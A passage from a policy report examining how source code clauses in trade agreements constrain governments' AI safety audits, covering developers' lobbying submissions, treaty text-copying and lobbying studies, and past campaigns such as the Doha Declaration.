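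Security exceptions are usually easier to meet. The WTO's traditional version covers a short list of situations, including war and other emergencies in international relations. The US-Mexico-Canada version has no such list and lets a government take measures that it considers necessary to protect its essential security interests. Canada could plausibly use it to justify inspecting a model capable of serious cyberattacks. That justification would be less convincing for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice. A government that stretches the exception also makes it easier for other governments to use it to justify measures the first government dislikes.

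The main text of Cambodia's ART contains no general or security exceptions that would excuse a demand for secrets. Malaysia's is only slightly better. In the *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (2025), both sides recognise their WTO rights to protect essential security and pursue other public policy objectives, but this does not excuse a breach of the agreement's own clause on source code. A footnote affirms Malaysia's right to regulate in the public interest, but it belongs to a different article, which bars Malaysia from discriminating against American digital services.

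That other article could cause problems for even the mildest of the five demands, a duty to publish a safety framework. If the threshold for a "frontier" model happened to cover only American developers, the US government might call that duty discriminatory, and the footnote would then be useful.

### Do the clauses do more harm than good?

Defenders of the clauses point out that some governments do use market access to obtain foreign technology. OECD research that Irion quotes describes concerns that officials use registration, certification and approval procedures to request sensitive information they do not appear to need. Governments can therefore use inspection before sale as a pretext for the abuse the clauses are meant to prevent, which is the best reason to be wary of a broad exception for such inspections.

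Jones and colleagues found little compelling evidence that the clauses give extra protection against forced technology transfers, not least because the governments that force them have not signed up. The EU, Japan, Britain and the United States write the clauses into agreements with one another, although, as Irion notes, nobody accuses them of the practice. They hope to set a standard for later deals with other countries. That is a reasonable strategy, and China's application to join the Pacific agreement may yet test it. But the clauses already constrain regulators in the countries that have accepted them, and the benefit depends on the governments that force transfers accepting them too.

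Leaks are more worrying for AI than for ordinary software because someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards. Each additional government that holds a copy increases the risk. But banning only transfers would address most of the danger and still allow supervised audits. The India-UK agreement instead lets authorities see code but requires them to limit access to people essential to the task.

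Governments also defend the clauses by pointing to their exceptions, as Prasada did in India. EDRi (2025), a network of European digital rights groups, still lists the clauses as a barrier to software oversight, even though the exceptions allow access in theory. The governments are right that the exceptions in all three texts let regulators demand source code after an incident, but whether they also allow audits before release depends on which treaty the country signed.

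The critics also object to how few people may use the exceptions. Irion objects that only public bodies can use them, which excludes academics, journalists and independent experts. Jones and colleagues add that the exceptions also leave out consumer groups and trade unions that want to check a system before a company introduces it, and people who settle disputes through mediation rather than in court. These gaps could matter a good deal to a worker fired by an algorithm, but they matter less for catastrophic risks. Few people want a model's weights to circulate widely, and a public authority can do most of the checking as long as it can hire outside specialists.

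Another argument is that auditors can learn little from code alone. This is largely true of language models, but Irion recounts how American academics found the section of code that cheated emissions tests in Volkswagen's diesel cars. The argument is a fair answer to critics who treat every source code clause as a disaster for AI safety. But it applies less to the monitoring software around a model, and it doesn't justify the ARTs, which also protect weights and test results.

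Finally, critics consider source code clauses redundant, since TRIPS already requires protection for software and trade secrets. A company can enforce those rights itself, while only a government can invoke a source code clause. But a foreign company may distrust the local courts, and Jones and colleagues concede that enforcing intellectual property abroad has well-known problems.

The scholarly opposition is also smaller than the number of publications suggests, because three of them are not independent of one another. Irion wrote two and co-wrote the third, the Oxford-led brief. A consumer federation commissioned the first, and the second received $5,000, too little to explain much, through a programme run by Public Citizen, an American advocacy group.

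### What has happened so far

The best-documented use of a source code clause against an AI law took place inside the European Commission, while the law was being drafted. Most Favoured Nation's *Digital Trade Rulez*, a trade policy newsletter, reports that the Commission's trade department reviewed a draft of the AI Act in April 2021 and wanted it to match Article 207, the source code clause in the EU's agreement with Britain. That agreement had begun to apply provisionally in January.

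In a note dated 9 April, the trade officials thanked the digital policy department for earlier changes to the rules on technical documentation and asked for further changes. The draft gave "full" access to source code to the authorities that police products on sale and the independent bodies that certify them. The trade officials wanted to delete "full" and specify that certifiers would get code only to assess whether a high-risk system met the rules. They also asked for confidentiality duties on everyone who saw the code. The Commission made all these changes before publishing the proposal later that month.

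This became public because Irion obtained the internal documents through a freedom of information request, according to *How trade commitments narrowed EU rules to access AI's source codes*, a report by the news site Euractiv. Article 207 preserves the general exceptions for certification, so the Commission could have kept "full" access and defended it if Britain complained. Jones and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that the EU had to reduce its regulatory ambitions to stay consistent with its trade agreements. The changes were also modest. Confidentiality duties are sensible with or without a treaty, and the final Act still lets authorities obtain source code under certain conditions.

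The Commission adjusted the draft to suit one agreement, although there is no sign that Britain had complained and no panel had interpreted the clause. Article 207 protects only British-owned software, but the AI Act has the same rules for developers from every country, so the change also limited access to American and Chinese code. An objection of this kind becomes public only if someone asks for the documents, so there may be other undiscovered cases.

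New Zealand's Waitangi Tribunal, which examines Māori claims that the Crown has broken its treaty obligations, has come closest to ruling on whether the exceptions are adequate. It reviewed the electronic commerce chapter of the Pacific agreement after Māori claimants raised concerns about biased assumptions in the design of algorithms and in training data. According to a passage quoted in Most Favoured Nation, the tribunal found the risks to Māori interests significant and held that relying on the agreement's exceptions fell short of the Crown's duty to protect those interests actively. New Zealand then stopped agreeing to source code clauses, including in its deal with Britain. However, the tribunal was applying New Zealand's founding treaty and did not decide whether any particular inspection would breach the clause.

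### Rewriting the exception

Jones and colleagues would rather remove source code clauses than repair them. Under their proposal, trade agreements would protect code through their articles on trade secrets. These articles follow TRIPS in targeting dishonest commercial practices, and new wording would clarify that regulating AI is not one. The intellectual property chapter of the India-UK agreement already comes close, since it lets each country treat disclosures required by its own law as honest. This approach would protect model weights from thieves and disloyal employees without blocking lawful audits.

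In October 2024, the brief could cite the United States and New Zealand as countries that had stopped seeking such clauses. The United States has since put even broader ones in the ARTs, so the clauses now look more likely to be amended than removed.

For governments that want to keep a clause, the brief recommends a narrow definition of source code that excludes APIs. It also recommends basing the exception for certification on the work someone does rather than the kind of organisation they belong to, so that a private auditor acting for a regulator would qualify. Its broadest suggestion is a provision for AI modelled on the EU's agreement with New Zealand, which lets each side take whatever measures it "deems appropriate" to protect personal data. Negotiators would then not have to update a list of exceptions whenever auditing methods change.

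An exception that covered all five demands, without going as far as the personal data model, could read as follows:

> Nothing in this Article prevents a Party from requiring a developer to give a regulatory body, or a person acting on its behalf, access to source code, model weights, training records or test results, before or after release, to assess an AI system's safety or compliance with the law. The Party shall protect this information against unauthorised disclosure, use it only for that assessment, and inspect it on the developer's premises or systems where this is sufficient.

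Including "before or after release" and omitting "specific" would settle the dispute over routine audits. The exception in the ARTs is narrower than the ban, and naming weights and test results would close that gap. The second sentence addresses developers' legitimate concerns, since a government that only wants to steal technology will find it harder to do so from a supervised terminal.

This wording has drawbacks. A government could still call industrial espionage a safety assessment, and the victim would have a harder case than under the present clauses, because it would have to prove misuse rather than just object to the demand. Developers would face more inspections in more countries, some with poor security, and might release their models late or not at all in small markets. Companies and regulators would also disagree over "where this is sufficient", with companies insisting on inspections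 at their own premises and regulators asking for copies. The exception would apply only to the source code article, but many digital trade agreements have a separate article that restricts demands for information about encryption. Jones and colleagues warn that developers might encrypt their systems to avoid scrutiny, so negotiators would have to amend that article too.

The wider exception would be politically harder for some governments to get than for others. Under Malaysia's Agreement on Reciprocal Trade, either side can request reasonable modifications and the other must consider them in good faith, but the United States could refuse or want something in return. Governments that have not yet accepted a final text are in a better position. CCIA lists the EU's framework agreement and India's framework interim agreement among the more preliminary American deals, and both governments could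 ask for the wider exception before they agree to the ban.

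## Lobbying documents: what AI developers and their associations have asked for

A government that asks the United States for a wider AI safety exception will face negotiators who have already heard from American technology companies. Much of what those companies want is on record because the White House invited comments on a national AI Action Plan in February 2025. Thousands of organisations and individuals responded, most by the 15 March deadline. The submissions show what each company was willing to request publicly under its own name, which may differ from what its lobbyists say in private.

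### Google's objection to disclosure rules

Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (13 March 2025) urged the US government to oppose compulsory disclosures that would reveal trade secrets, let competitors duplicate products, or show adversaries how to get around a model's safeguards. The company said that overly broad rules, such as those the EU was considering, harm security and innovation "while providing little public benefit".

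Google did not say whether it meant publication or confidential disclosure to a regulator. The request as worded covers both, because a company divulges a trade secret even when it gives one to an official in confidence. But Google's worries about copying and helping attackers apply mainly to publication.

Google mentioned neither source code nor model weights. It wanted "strong digital trade rules in future trade agreements", which could include a source code clause but could equally mean rules on data flows or customs duties. It also accepted some disclosure, recommending model cards (short public descriptions of a model) and technical reports. It thought developers should give business customers any documents on how a model was trained that they need to comply with the law.

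### "Test once, run everywhere"

Google's other request was for an international norm of "home government" testing for AI with "national security-critical capabilities". This request has attracted less attention but could affect safety inspectors more. Under the norm, a developer would work with its own government on "narrowly targeted" assessments. Other countries could then recognise the results under reciprocity arrangements and admit the model to their markets "without the need for additional government evaluations".

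Google's proposal was weaker than the norm Fortune (2025) described, under which only a company's home government would get to evaluate its models deeply. Google called the home government's tests narrow, and it proposed to "enable" other nations to accept the results without forbidding them from running their own tests. But a country that promised market access based on those results would give up its right to insist on its own tests first, so for countries that joined, the effect could be close to what Fortune described. Google also hoped that American-backed standards would keep foreign governments from requiring "duplicative pre-deployment testing". The short summary on Google's blog omits the proposal and mentions only "combatting restrictive foreign AI barriers" and work on shared protocols.

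The proposal has reasonable arguments behind it. Testing whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon takes classified knowledge that most countries lack. If fewer governments handle a model's secrets, there are fewer places to steal them from. A small country that insists on its own tests may simply get the model later than its neighbours.

The proposal's main weakness is that American testing is voluntary, and Google asked for it to stay that way, so a country that relied on it would depend on tests that developers could refuse. American testing has expanded since then. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test early versions of their models, some with reduced safeguards, according to Tech Newsday's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to share AI models with U.S. government* (2026). The center had already completed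 more than 40 assessments, and OpenAI and Anthropic had similar agreements. But these agreements give inspectors in other countries no right to see the results.

A home government may also be lenient with an important exporter. Aviation regulators have long relied on one another's certificates, which saves repeated work. But after two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, European regulators grounded the model before American regulators did, and reviewed it themselves before letting it fly again. Relying on other countries' certificates worked well in ordinary times partly because regulators had kept the skills and legal power to check aircraft themselves.

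American developers don't want their own government to depend on foreign tests. OpenAI asked the federal government to evaluate foreign models for back doors, and Anthropic wanted Washington to be able to assess any powerful system, "foreign or domestic". If every country had to accept the tests of a developer's home government, the United States would have to accept Beijing's assessment of a Chinese model. Google could answer that it wanted to develop the standards with "aligned countries". That would limit the arrangement to allies, and each would still have to decide how far to trust the others' tests.

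### The request to protect model weights

Fourteen American business associations, including the US Chamber of Commerce, the National Association of Manufacturers and CCIA, wrote to President Trump about the same plan on 12 March 2025, the day before Google's submission. They complained that foreign governments were forcing companies to disclose AI source code and algorithms, but did not name a country or law that required this. They asked the administration to enforce digital trade commitments that protect "algorithmic and source-code integrity (including model weights)" from "exploitation or forced transfer".

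It is unclear whether weights count as source code. A treaty that adopted the three words about weights would settle that question in the developers' favour, which could make a large practical difference.

In one respect, the associations asked for less than existing treaties already provide. An inspector who examines weights on a developer's premises and takes nothing away has not forced a transfer, and the inspection could hardly be called exploitation. But the associations' complaint about forced disclosure suggests that they also objected to access.

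The associations also wanted the United States to pursue AI objectives in every forthcoming trade negotiation and to try to shape the AI agenda at the UN, the G7, the G20, the OECD and the WTO. They called the EU's AI rules a burden on American innovation and warned that Brazil's planned law might inhibit trade. They favoured voluntary evaluations with the US government, partly so that foreign regulators would accept American models. Their position resembles Google's home-government proposal, but they did not ask other countries to give up their own tests.

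A joint letter is poor evidence of what any particular AI developer wants. The signatories represented manufacturers and small businesses as well as software firms, and the letter doesn't show which members cared about model weights. A developer can also benefit from a request like this without having to defend it in public. Such associations can also reach negotiators through the trade advisory committees.

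### What the other developers asked for

OpenAI did not join Google in opposing foreign disclosure rules. Its March submission, signed by its global affairs chief, Christopher Lehane (2025), contains no request about source code or foreign governments' access to company secrets. The company proposed a "purely voluntary" partnership with the federal government, with testing on secure federal premises and strong protection for any information companies shared. In return, participating companies would be exempt from state laws on the security of frontier models. On copyright, OpenAI did want Washington to stop "less innovative countries" from imposing their legal regimes on American AI firms.

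In a second submission that October, OpenAI asked the government to exempt sensitive technical data that companies voluntarily share with CAISI from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request federal records (Lehane, 2025). The company also wanted CAISI to help "guard against burdensome international regulations" by coordinating American representation in standards bodies.

The exemption would restrict publication without limiting regulators' access, much as the TRIPS rule on test data does. OpenAI argued that companies will share more if they don't fear their information will be released, which is plausible for a voluntary scheme. But American agencies can already withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information. The new exemption would probably matter most for technical findings that are embarrassing or alarming but not commercially secret, which the public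 has the most to gain from seeing.

Anthropic (2025) put more emphasis on testing. In its March submission, it argued that developers should have to test their systems if evidence shows that AI poses critical national security risks, and that the government first needs the capacity to gather such evidence. In its proposals on testing, export controls and security, Anthropic did not ask for limits on what foreign regulators may see. It also reported that the American and British institutes had run voluntary security exercises on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so at least one leading developer had accepted testing by a second government as useful.

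After the White House published the Action Plan, Anthropic called transparency standards for AI development a crucial next step. In September 2025 it endorsed California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents but lets them redact trade secrets. We can't infer from this endorsement whether Anthropic would let a foreign inspector examine its models' weights.

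The evidence on Microsoft and Meta is thinner. PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want in the US AI* lists Microsoft's priorities as energy, data, security and skills, and Meta's as open models, copyright, government use of AI and relief from state laws. Neither list mentions foreign disclosure rules, but each is only a few lines long and could easily omit a minor request. Microsoft had earlier supported a coordinated global licensing regime for frontier models, according to AGORA's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Microsoft)*, a policy database entry that a second editor had not yet checked. Licensing would normally require a company to show a regulator more information.

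Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* reported that Meta devoted most of its submission to defending its practice of releasing model weights for anyone to download. Meta mainly feared that the United States might restrict those releases through export controls. The French developer Mistral similarly told American officials that public access to weights improves research and security. Even a developer that publishes its weights may want to protect its training data and internal records.

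In their Action Plan submissions, Google asked for limits on compulsory disclosure, and a group of associations asked for protection of weights. Neither request should be attributed to AI developers as a whole. A company that left foreign disclosure rules out of its submission may have raised them elsewhere. The US Trade Representative also takes comments each year for its report on foreign trade barriers, and it consulted the public before the 2026 review of the US-Mexico-Canada Agreement.

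### The reasons they give

Theft is the companies' most serious stated concern. OpenAI wanted stronger security for weights in overseas data centres, and Anthropic warned that the theft of even one frontier model could seriously damage American export controls, because the thief would gain the product of chips it was not allowed to buy. The risk of theft is a stronger reason to avoid sending copies of weights to regulators than to avoid supervised inspection. Anthropic also asked for technical standards that would keep weights encrypted while a model is running, and the same technology might one day make outside inspections safer.

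Google's concern about copying also applies to confidential filings if officials leak them or later take jobs with a rival. Secrecy duties reduce that risk only in countries that enforce them. Regulators can publish their conclusions but keep the method secret, which avoids giving attackers the "roadmap" that Google warned about.

Google and the associations also objected to conflicting or duplicate national rules. Repeated tests cost money and take time, but a second team may find a fault that the first one missed, and countries need to test for different things. Indonesia would learn little from an American national security assessment about how a model gives medical advice in Javanese. Google's proposal doesn't make clear whether other governments would give up every evaluation before release or only tests of the same security risks. A safety regulator could accept the narrower version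 much more easily.

### Comparing the requests with later treaties

Negotiators concluded the first Agreements on Reciprocal Trade in October 2025, seven months after these submissions. The table compares the main requests about foreign governments with the ten agreements in CCIA's guide.

| Request | Who made it | Result in the ten ARTs |
|---|---|---|
| Protect source code and algorithms from forced disclosure | Associations | Present, with an exception for specific investigations |
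| Name model weights as protected | Associations | Absent, although "technology" and "proprietary knowledge" very likely cover them |
| Oppose disclosure rules that reveal trade secrets | Google | Present, but only for demands made as a condition of doing business |
| Have other countries accept the home government's AI evaluations | Google | Weaker: eight partners accept American standards or tests for goods, which probably excludes models that people use online |
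| Deter foreign AI rules that burden American companies | Google and the associations | Weaker: all ten partners promise not to discriminate against American digital services, but can still regulate every company alike |
| Include AI objectives in trade agreements | Associations | Weaker: general digital rules also affect AI, but CCIA's guide has no category for AI rules |

Outside the ARTs, the preliminary American deals with Britain, the EU and India mostly commit both sides to further talks on accepting each other's tests. India, for example, agreed to decide within six months of its deal taking effect whether American or international standards and testing requirements are acceptable in certain sectors.

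The match on source code is weak evidence of the associations' influence. The United States had already put a source code clause in the US-Mexico-Canada Agreement in 2018, and the associations praised that agreement, described the policy as longstanding, and asked officials to continue it. The ARTs' broader phrase, "other proprietary knowledge", comes from investment treaties, and neither Google nor the associations had used it. India and the EU also agreed on a source code clause in a negotiation without the United States, so governments can adopt these rules for their own reasons.

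Officials and companies may also have wanted the same things from the start. President Trump had ordered a policy of American AI dominance in January 2025, and Google opened its submission by welcoming that aim and quoting Vice President Vance. Companies that know what an administration wants have good reason to phrase their requests in the same terms, so some requests will match the resulting policy even if nobody in government read them.

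A match between a company's requests and government policy can mislead readers about the company's influence. In its response to the Action Plan, Anthropic noted that many of the recommendations reflected its own submission, and mentioned faster permits for data centres and energy. But OpenAI and Google had also asked for faster permits, and Anthropic's submission had praised Trump for making energy supply a priority from his first day in office.

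The request on weights is a better test of influence because it was specific and unusual. The phrase "including model weights" did not appear in the ARTs. If it had appeared a few months after the letter, that would have been fairly strong evidence of influence, like the passages that American negotiators copied from the business draft of TRIPS. Negotiators may have rejected the phrase, thought the broader wording made it unnecessary, or never considered it. Its absence shows only that the associations did not get their wording, and they may still have got the protection they wanted.

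If the final text of either the EU or the Indian deal mentions model weights, dated drafts could show whether the wording came from an industry proposal, American officials or the other government.

### Texts that companies sign beside governments

Companies can also help make international commitments by signing them. On 9 November 2026, ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, and six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

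The Paris Call is a declaration, so no government can use it to block an inspector's demand or to justify tariffs. Regulators can even quote it to show that three leading developers have publicly accepted outside testing in principle. But the phrase "where appropriate" leaves open who decides what is appropriate. A developer could give one evaluator a week with a finished model and claim to have kept its promise. In a trade dispute, its home government could also cite the declaration or the evaluators' contracts to argue that a compulsory audit is unnecessary.

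The list of signatories doesn't show who suggested the phrase, because companies and states endorsed the same finished text. If a company suggested it, that company narrowed its own commitment before making it, whereas a government may have been protecting its own freedom to decide when to test.

Two larger texts are not yet written. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called for a global framework on AI risks within a year, according to Al Jazeera. The UK Prime Minister's Office says Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks.

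## Statistical studies: copied treaty text and corporate lobbying

Officials who draft a trade agreement usually borrow from earlier ones, so a company that gets its wording into one treaty may later find it in many others. Political scientists have measured this borrowing with methods similar to plagiarism detection. Economists have used American lobbying disclosures to identify which firms lobby for or against trade agreements. Both kinds of study cover far more cases than a history of TRIPS can, but they cannot show who wrote a particular clause.

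### Measuring copied text

A program first cuts each treaty into short, overlapping sequences of words. It then counts how many of the newer treaty's sequences also appear in the older one. Suppose an early treaty contains this invented sentence:

> No party shall require access to source code as a condition of sale.

A later treaty has a slightly longer version:

> No party shall require access to source code or algorithms as a condition of sale.

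If the program uses three-word sequences, the later sentence has 13 of them, starting with "No party shall", "party shall require" and "shall require access". Nine also appear in the earlier sentence, and the other four each include at least one of the two new words. The overlap is therefore 9 out of 13, or 69 per cent. Measured the other way, 9 of the earlier sentence's 11 sequences appear in the later one, or 82 per cent.

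Researchers can use longer sequences to avoid chance matches, since a phrase like "of this agreement" is common in treaties. But at any length, the score measures only shared wording. If the later sentence had read "Each party may require access to source code as a condition of sale", it would have given regulators the power that the first sentence denied them, yet it would have scored 73 per cent, more than the version that only added algorithms. A high score is a good way to find copied passages, but a lawyer still has to read the words that changed.

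### Whose words are in the TPP?

The political scientists Todd Allee and Andrew Lugg used this method to compare the Trans-Pacific Partnership with 74 earlier trade agreements that its members had signed. The ten closest matches were all American agreements, although the United States was only one of twelve members. The most controversial chapters also drew heavily on American texts. A trade law blog excerpted the study in *Who Wrote the TPP?* (2016).

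This is good evidence that American negotiators influenced the wording more than anyone else. But it is weaker than ten independent matches would be. American trade agreements resemble one another, so a text close to one of them is probably close to the others.

The result also doesn't show where the source code clause came from. The Software Freedom Law Center found nearly the same words in a Japanese proposal from another negotiation, so the clause could have come from Japan even if most of the treaty's language is American.

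Allee and Manfred Elsig compared the texts of several hundred trade agreements and found that at least 100 copied 80 per cent or more of their contents from a single earlier treaty, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are the Contents of International Treaties Copied and Pasted?* (2019). Many copied 95 per cent or more, and some important chapters contained even more copying than the agreements as a whole. The governments that copied most were those with little negotiating capacity, which rely on existing templates, and powerful ones that want to spread their own rules.

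Among the passages that CCIA quotes from the Agreements on Reciprocal Trade, Ecuador's and Guatemala's articles on entry into force are identical, and Bangladesh's and Indonesia's differ only in the number of days. Copying such an article harms nobody. But a similarity score gives each of its words the same weight as a word in the ban on demanding source code, so a high score for a whole agreement may reflect mostly harmless text.

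Two agreements can also match because both contain text from a third. *The Presence of the World Trade Organization within Preferential Trade Agreements*, a text study, found WTO agreements far more present in later trade deals than researchers had realised. A researcher who ignored this could credit Washington with wording that came from the WTO.

Copying can help regulators too. *Boilerplate in International Trade Agreements* (Peacock, Milewicz and Snidal, 2019) examines 348 agreements and describes how negotiators combine copied language with provisions written for the particular agreement. Malaysia's ART, for example, reuses several exceptions from the TPP. An exception for AI safety will be easier to get if a government can copy one from an existing treaty.

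### How many agreements have a source code clause?

The best source of counts is TAPED, a University of Lucerne dataset that codes the digital provisions of trade agreements signed since 2000. Its September 2026 release covers more than 467 agreements and 130 features (Burri and Vasquez Callo-Müller, *TAPED*). The most detailed published breakdown of its source code clauses appears to be in *The Evolution of Digital Trade Law* (Burri, Vásquez Callo-Müller and Kugler, 2024), which counted 23 agreements with such a clause among the 432 concluded by November 2023. All but one of the clauses were binding. 122 agreements had a whole chapter on digital trade, so most agreements with such a chapter had no source code clause.

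The clauses became much more common after 2019. Burri and colleagues found them in 11 of the 383 agreements from 2000 to 2019 (3 per cent) and in 12 of the 49 from 2020 onwards (24 per cent). The difference is this large partly because the first period starts in 2000, and governments wrote hardly any such clauses before 2015. The table shows the binding clauses by year of signature.

| Year signed | Binding clauses | Agreements |
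|---|---|---|
| 2000–2019 | 11 | Including US-Mexico-Canada and US-Japan |
| 2020 | 3 | Australia-Singapore, Japan-UK, EU-UK |
| 2021 | 3 | UK with Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway; Chile-Paraguay; Australia-UK |
| 2022 | 3 | Singapore with the Pacific Alliance (Chile, Colombia, Mexico and Peru); Singapore-UK; Korea-Singapore |
| 2023, to November | 2 | EU-New Zealand; Moldova with Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland |

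Of the eleven binding clauses from 2020 onwards, Britain signed five and Singapore four, including one with each other. The United States signed none. Burri (2025), in *Human Rights Implications of Digital Trade Law*, concluded that the United States had definitively given up promoting digital trade rules when it withdrew its source code proposal at the WTO in October 2023, and that Singapore had replaced it as the leading rule-maker.

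The American retreat lasted about two years. Since October 2025 the United States has concluded ten ARTs with source code clauses, twice as many as Britain signed in the four years to 2023. Those ten and India's agreements with Britain and the EU bring the earlier total of 23 to 35. This is a minimum, because other governments have kept signing digital agreements since 2023.

The total includes texts that bind nobody, because TAPED counts agreements that never took effect and others that a later treaty replaced. Several of the ARTs may not be in force either. The 2023 figure may be slightly low, because the list of binding clauses behind it omits Britain's digital agreement with Ukraine, although Jones and colleagues discuss that agreement's source code clause.

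The list also shows that New Zealand accepted one of these clauses from the EU in 2023, so the story that it stopped agreeing to them after the Waitangi Tribunal's report is wrong. Perhaps it cared more about access to the European market.

The count treats strong and weak clauses alike, which is its main weakness for an AI inspector. Under the *TAPED Codebook* (Burri and Vásquez Callo-Müller, 2025), coders give an agreement a 0 if it does not ban demands for source code, a 1 if the ban is non-binding and a 2 if it is binding. The EU-UK clause, with its long list of exceptions, therefore gets the same 2 as the US-Mexico-Canada clause. A separate item records whether the clause mentions algorithms, which at least six did by 2023. The count shows how far the rule has spread, but a researcher would have to read the exceptions one by one to find out how many countries may audit a model before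 release.

### Which firms lobby on trade agreements?

Economists used to think of trade lobbying mainly as domestic firms asking for protection from imports. Michael Blanga-Gubbay, Paola Conconi and Mathieu Parenti explain in a VoxEU column that this model suits a tariff on a single product. But a trade agreement gives exporters access to foreign markets and manufacturers cheaper parts, so some firms have a reason to lobby for it.

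The three economists tested this with the reports that American firms file under the Lobbying Disclosure Act. For each US trade agreement, they identified which firms had lobbied for or against ratification and how much effort each had put in. *Lobbying for Globalisation* (2025) reports that large multinationals dominated the lobbying and favoured the agreements. An earlier version, *Globalization for sale* (2020), found that virtually every firm that lobbied supported ratification. The economists argue that this is because the firms that gain from an agreement have more at stake than the firms that lose. Firms also spent more when an agreement promised them larger gains and when politicians were less likely to vote for it.

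Other researchers have found a similar imbalance. According to Kalyanpur's *The Price of Power*, the political scientist Iain Osgood counted over 4,300 firms that had publicly supported freer trade and only 301 that had opposed it. Kalyanpur also describes a study of Fortune 500 companies' lobbying on the TPP, in which firms with more links to international supply chains were much more likely to lobby for liberalisation.

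But a firm can support an agreement overall and still want parts of it to shield the firm from competition. In *Pro Trade, Against Competition*, Van Ommeren disputes the view that large, productive companies always favour open markets, because they also compete strategically with one another. A source code clause is hard to classify as either opening markets or limiting competition, because it removes a barrier to selling software abroad and also keeps a company's secrets from foreign officials. The company might value that secrecy even if its exports never grew.

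A larger problem for studying AI oversight is that the disclosure data measure lobbying on ratification, when negotiators have normally finished the text. A software company that lobbied Congress to approve the US-Mexico-Canada Agreement may have cared about source code, data flows or something else. The reports list the issues a firm lobbied on and the government bodies it contacted, but not the wording it proposed or how much it spent on each clause.

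American law also doesn't treat advice that members give on federal advisory committees as a lobbying contact, so the disclosures leave out advice like that of the digital economy advisers, who read and praised the source code clause in 2018. The disclosures may be even less useful for the ARTs, which the United States concluded outside the fast-track procedure, because without a vote in Congress there is no ratification campaign to measure.

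These figures also cannot show that lobbying works. If almost every firm that lobbies is on the same side, there are too few cases in which the other side spent more for researchers to compare how the two sides did. The firms may support finished agreements because negotiators had already given them what they wanted, or because governments only start negotiations that large exporters are likely to welcome.

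None of these studies tests whether a seat on a trade advisory committee changes a treaty. Simply comparing firms with and without seats would be misleading, because the firms with the most at stake are the most likely to apply. The GAO reported in 2007 that some committees had been unable to meet for periods of time. Those periods might allow a better test, because a researcher could check whether the affected industries got less of what they wanted in agreements negotiated then. But there would be few such agreements, and companies could have phoned the negotiators instead.

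### How the statistics bear on the TRIPS history

The copying studies support the TRIPS history's account of drafting. The revised American proposal of 1988 shared some wording with the business draft, and Allee and Elsig's results suggest that such borrowing is normal. The studies also make it more plausible that the bilateral deals of the 1980s prepared the way for TRIPS, because powerful governments spread their preferred wording from one agreement to the next.

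The results are less useful for predicting how much of a text drafted by businesses would remain after a worldwide negotiation. Most trade agreements are between two countries or a small group, and one country often has far more bargaining power than the others. More than a hundred governments signed TRIPS, and they rewrote its rule on compulsory licences against American wishes.

The lobbying studies weaken Sell's argument that the companies succeeded partly because of a small and unusually skilful group of lobbyists. If large multinationals nearly always dominate the lobbying on trade agreements, the imbalance between Pfizer and its opponents was fairly ordinary and can't explain why patents did so much better than investment rules in the same talks. This comparison is rough because the disclosure data come from later agreements and cover only American politics. American lobbying reports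 would not have recorded the Intellectual Property Committee's most important calls in 1986, which went to executives in Europe and Japan.

The source code counts also fit the TRIPS pattern less well than critics of the technology industry might expect. *Norm Entrepreneurship in Digital Trade* describes earlier American digital rules, including those on source code, as aimed at measures that large US technology companies considered obstacles to their business. Yet between 2020 and 2023 the clause spread through agreements that did not include the United States. Britain and Singapore may have wanted it for their own reasons, or their negotiators may have kept an article that was already in the template. If the second explanation is right, AI developers could benefit from a clause for years without asking for it again.

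## Compared campaigns: when opponents stopped or narrowed such rules

Opponents have several times stopped or narrowed international rules that large companies wanted, including an American proposal on source code. If nobody objects, a source code clause can stay in a treaty template for years. The opponents formed counter-coalitions, which are alliances of groups, officials or states that resist a rule business has sought. Four prominent cases date from 2001, 2012, 2019 and 2023, though the 2023 success was soon partly reversed. Three other attempts achieved much less, and they help test campaigners' explanations for the successes.

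### AIDS drugs and the Doha Declaration

TRIPS obliged many developing countries to grant patents on medicines for the first time, and the AIDS epidemic soon showed how this could make treatment unaffordable. Around 2000, the companies that held the patents charged $10,000 to $15,000 per patient per year for the antiretroviral drugs that control HIV. 't Hoen, Berger and colleagues (2011) write in *Driving a decade of change* that only one in a thousand people with HIV in Africa then had access to treatment.

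South Africa amended its Medicines Act in 1997 to make cheap drugs easier to obtain. Early the next year, 41 drug companies (39 in some accounts) and their trade association sued Nelson Mandela's government, arguing that the changes breached both the constitution and TRIPS. The companies had some reason to worry, since the amendment gave the health minister wide powers over patented medicines and other countries might have copied it. But Mandela's government was a very sympathetic opponent. *Redressing the Corporate Cultivation of Consumption* (Friel, 2020) describes how activists used slogans such as "copy = life" and attacked Vice President Al Gore, whose government backed the companies.

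In early 2001 the Treatment Action Campaign, a South African group that fought for access to AIDS drugs, submitted a court brief that drew attention to the patients. Around the same time, the Indian company Cipla publicly offered a three-drug treatment for $350 a year, so anyone could see how much the patents added to the price. The companies that had brought the case dropped it in April after a worldwide outcry.

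Campaigners, the weaker side, had also used forum shifting by taking the dispute to the World Health Organization (WHO), where health ministries have more influence than trade ministries. In 1999 the WHO's assembly asked the organisation to assess how trade agreements affect health, according to *Patent challenges in the procurement and supply of generic new essential medicines*. Friel overstates that resolution by treating it as an early version of the Doha Declaration, but it did give health officials a part in trade debates.

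In June 2001 a group of developing countries submitted a paper to the WTO. *Trips and Public health* stated that nothing in TRIPS "should prevent Members from taking measures to protect public health". Five months later, ministers meeting in Doha adopted this sentence almost word for word, in a slightly stronger form, declaring that TRIPS "does not and should not prevent" such measures. Similar wording also shows the companies' influence on the American proposal of 1988.

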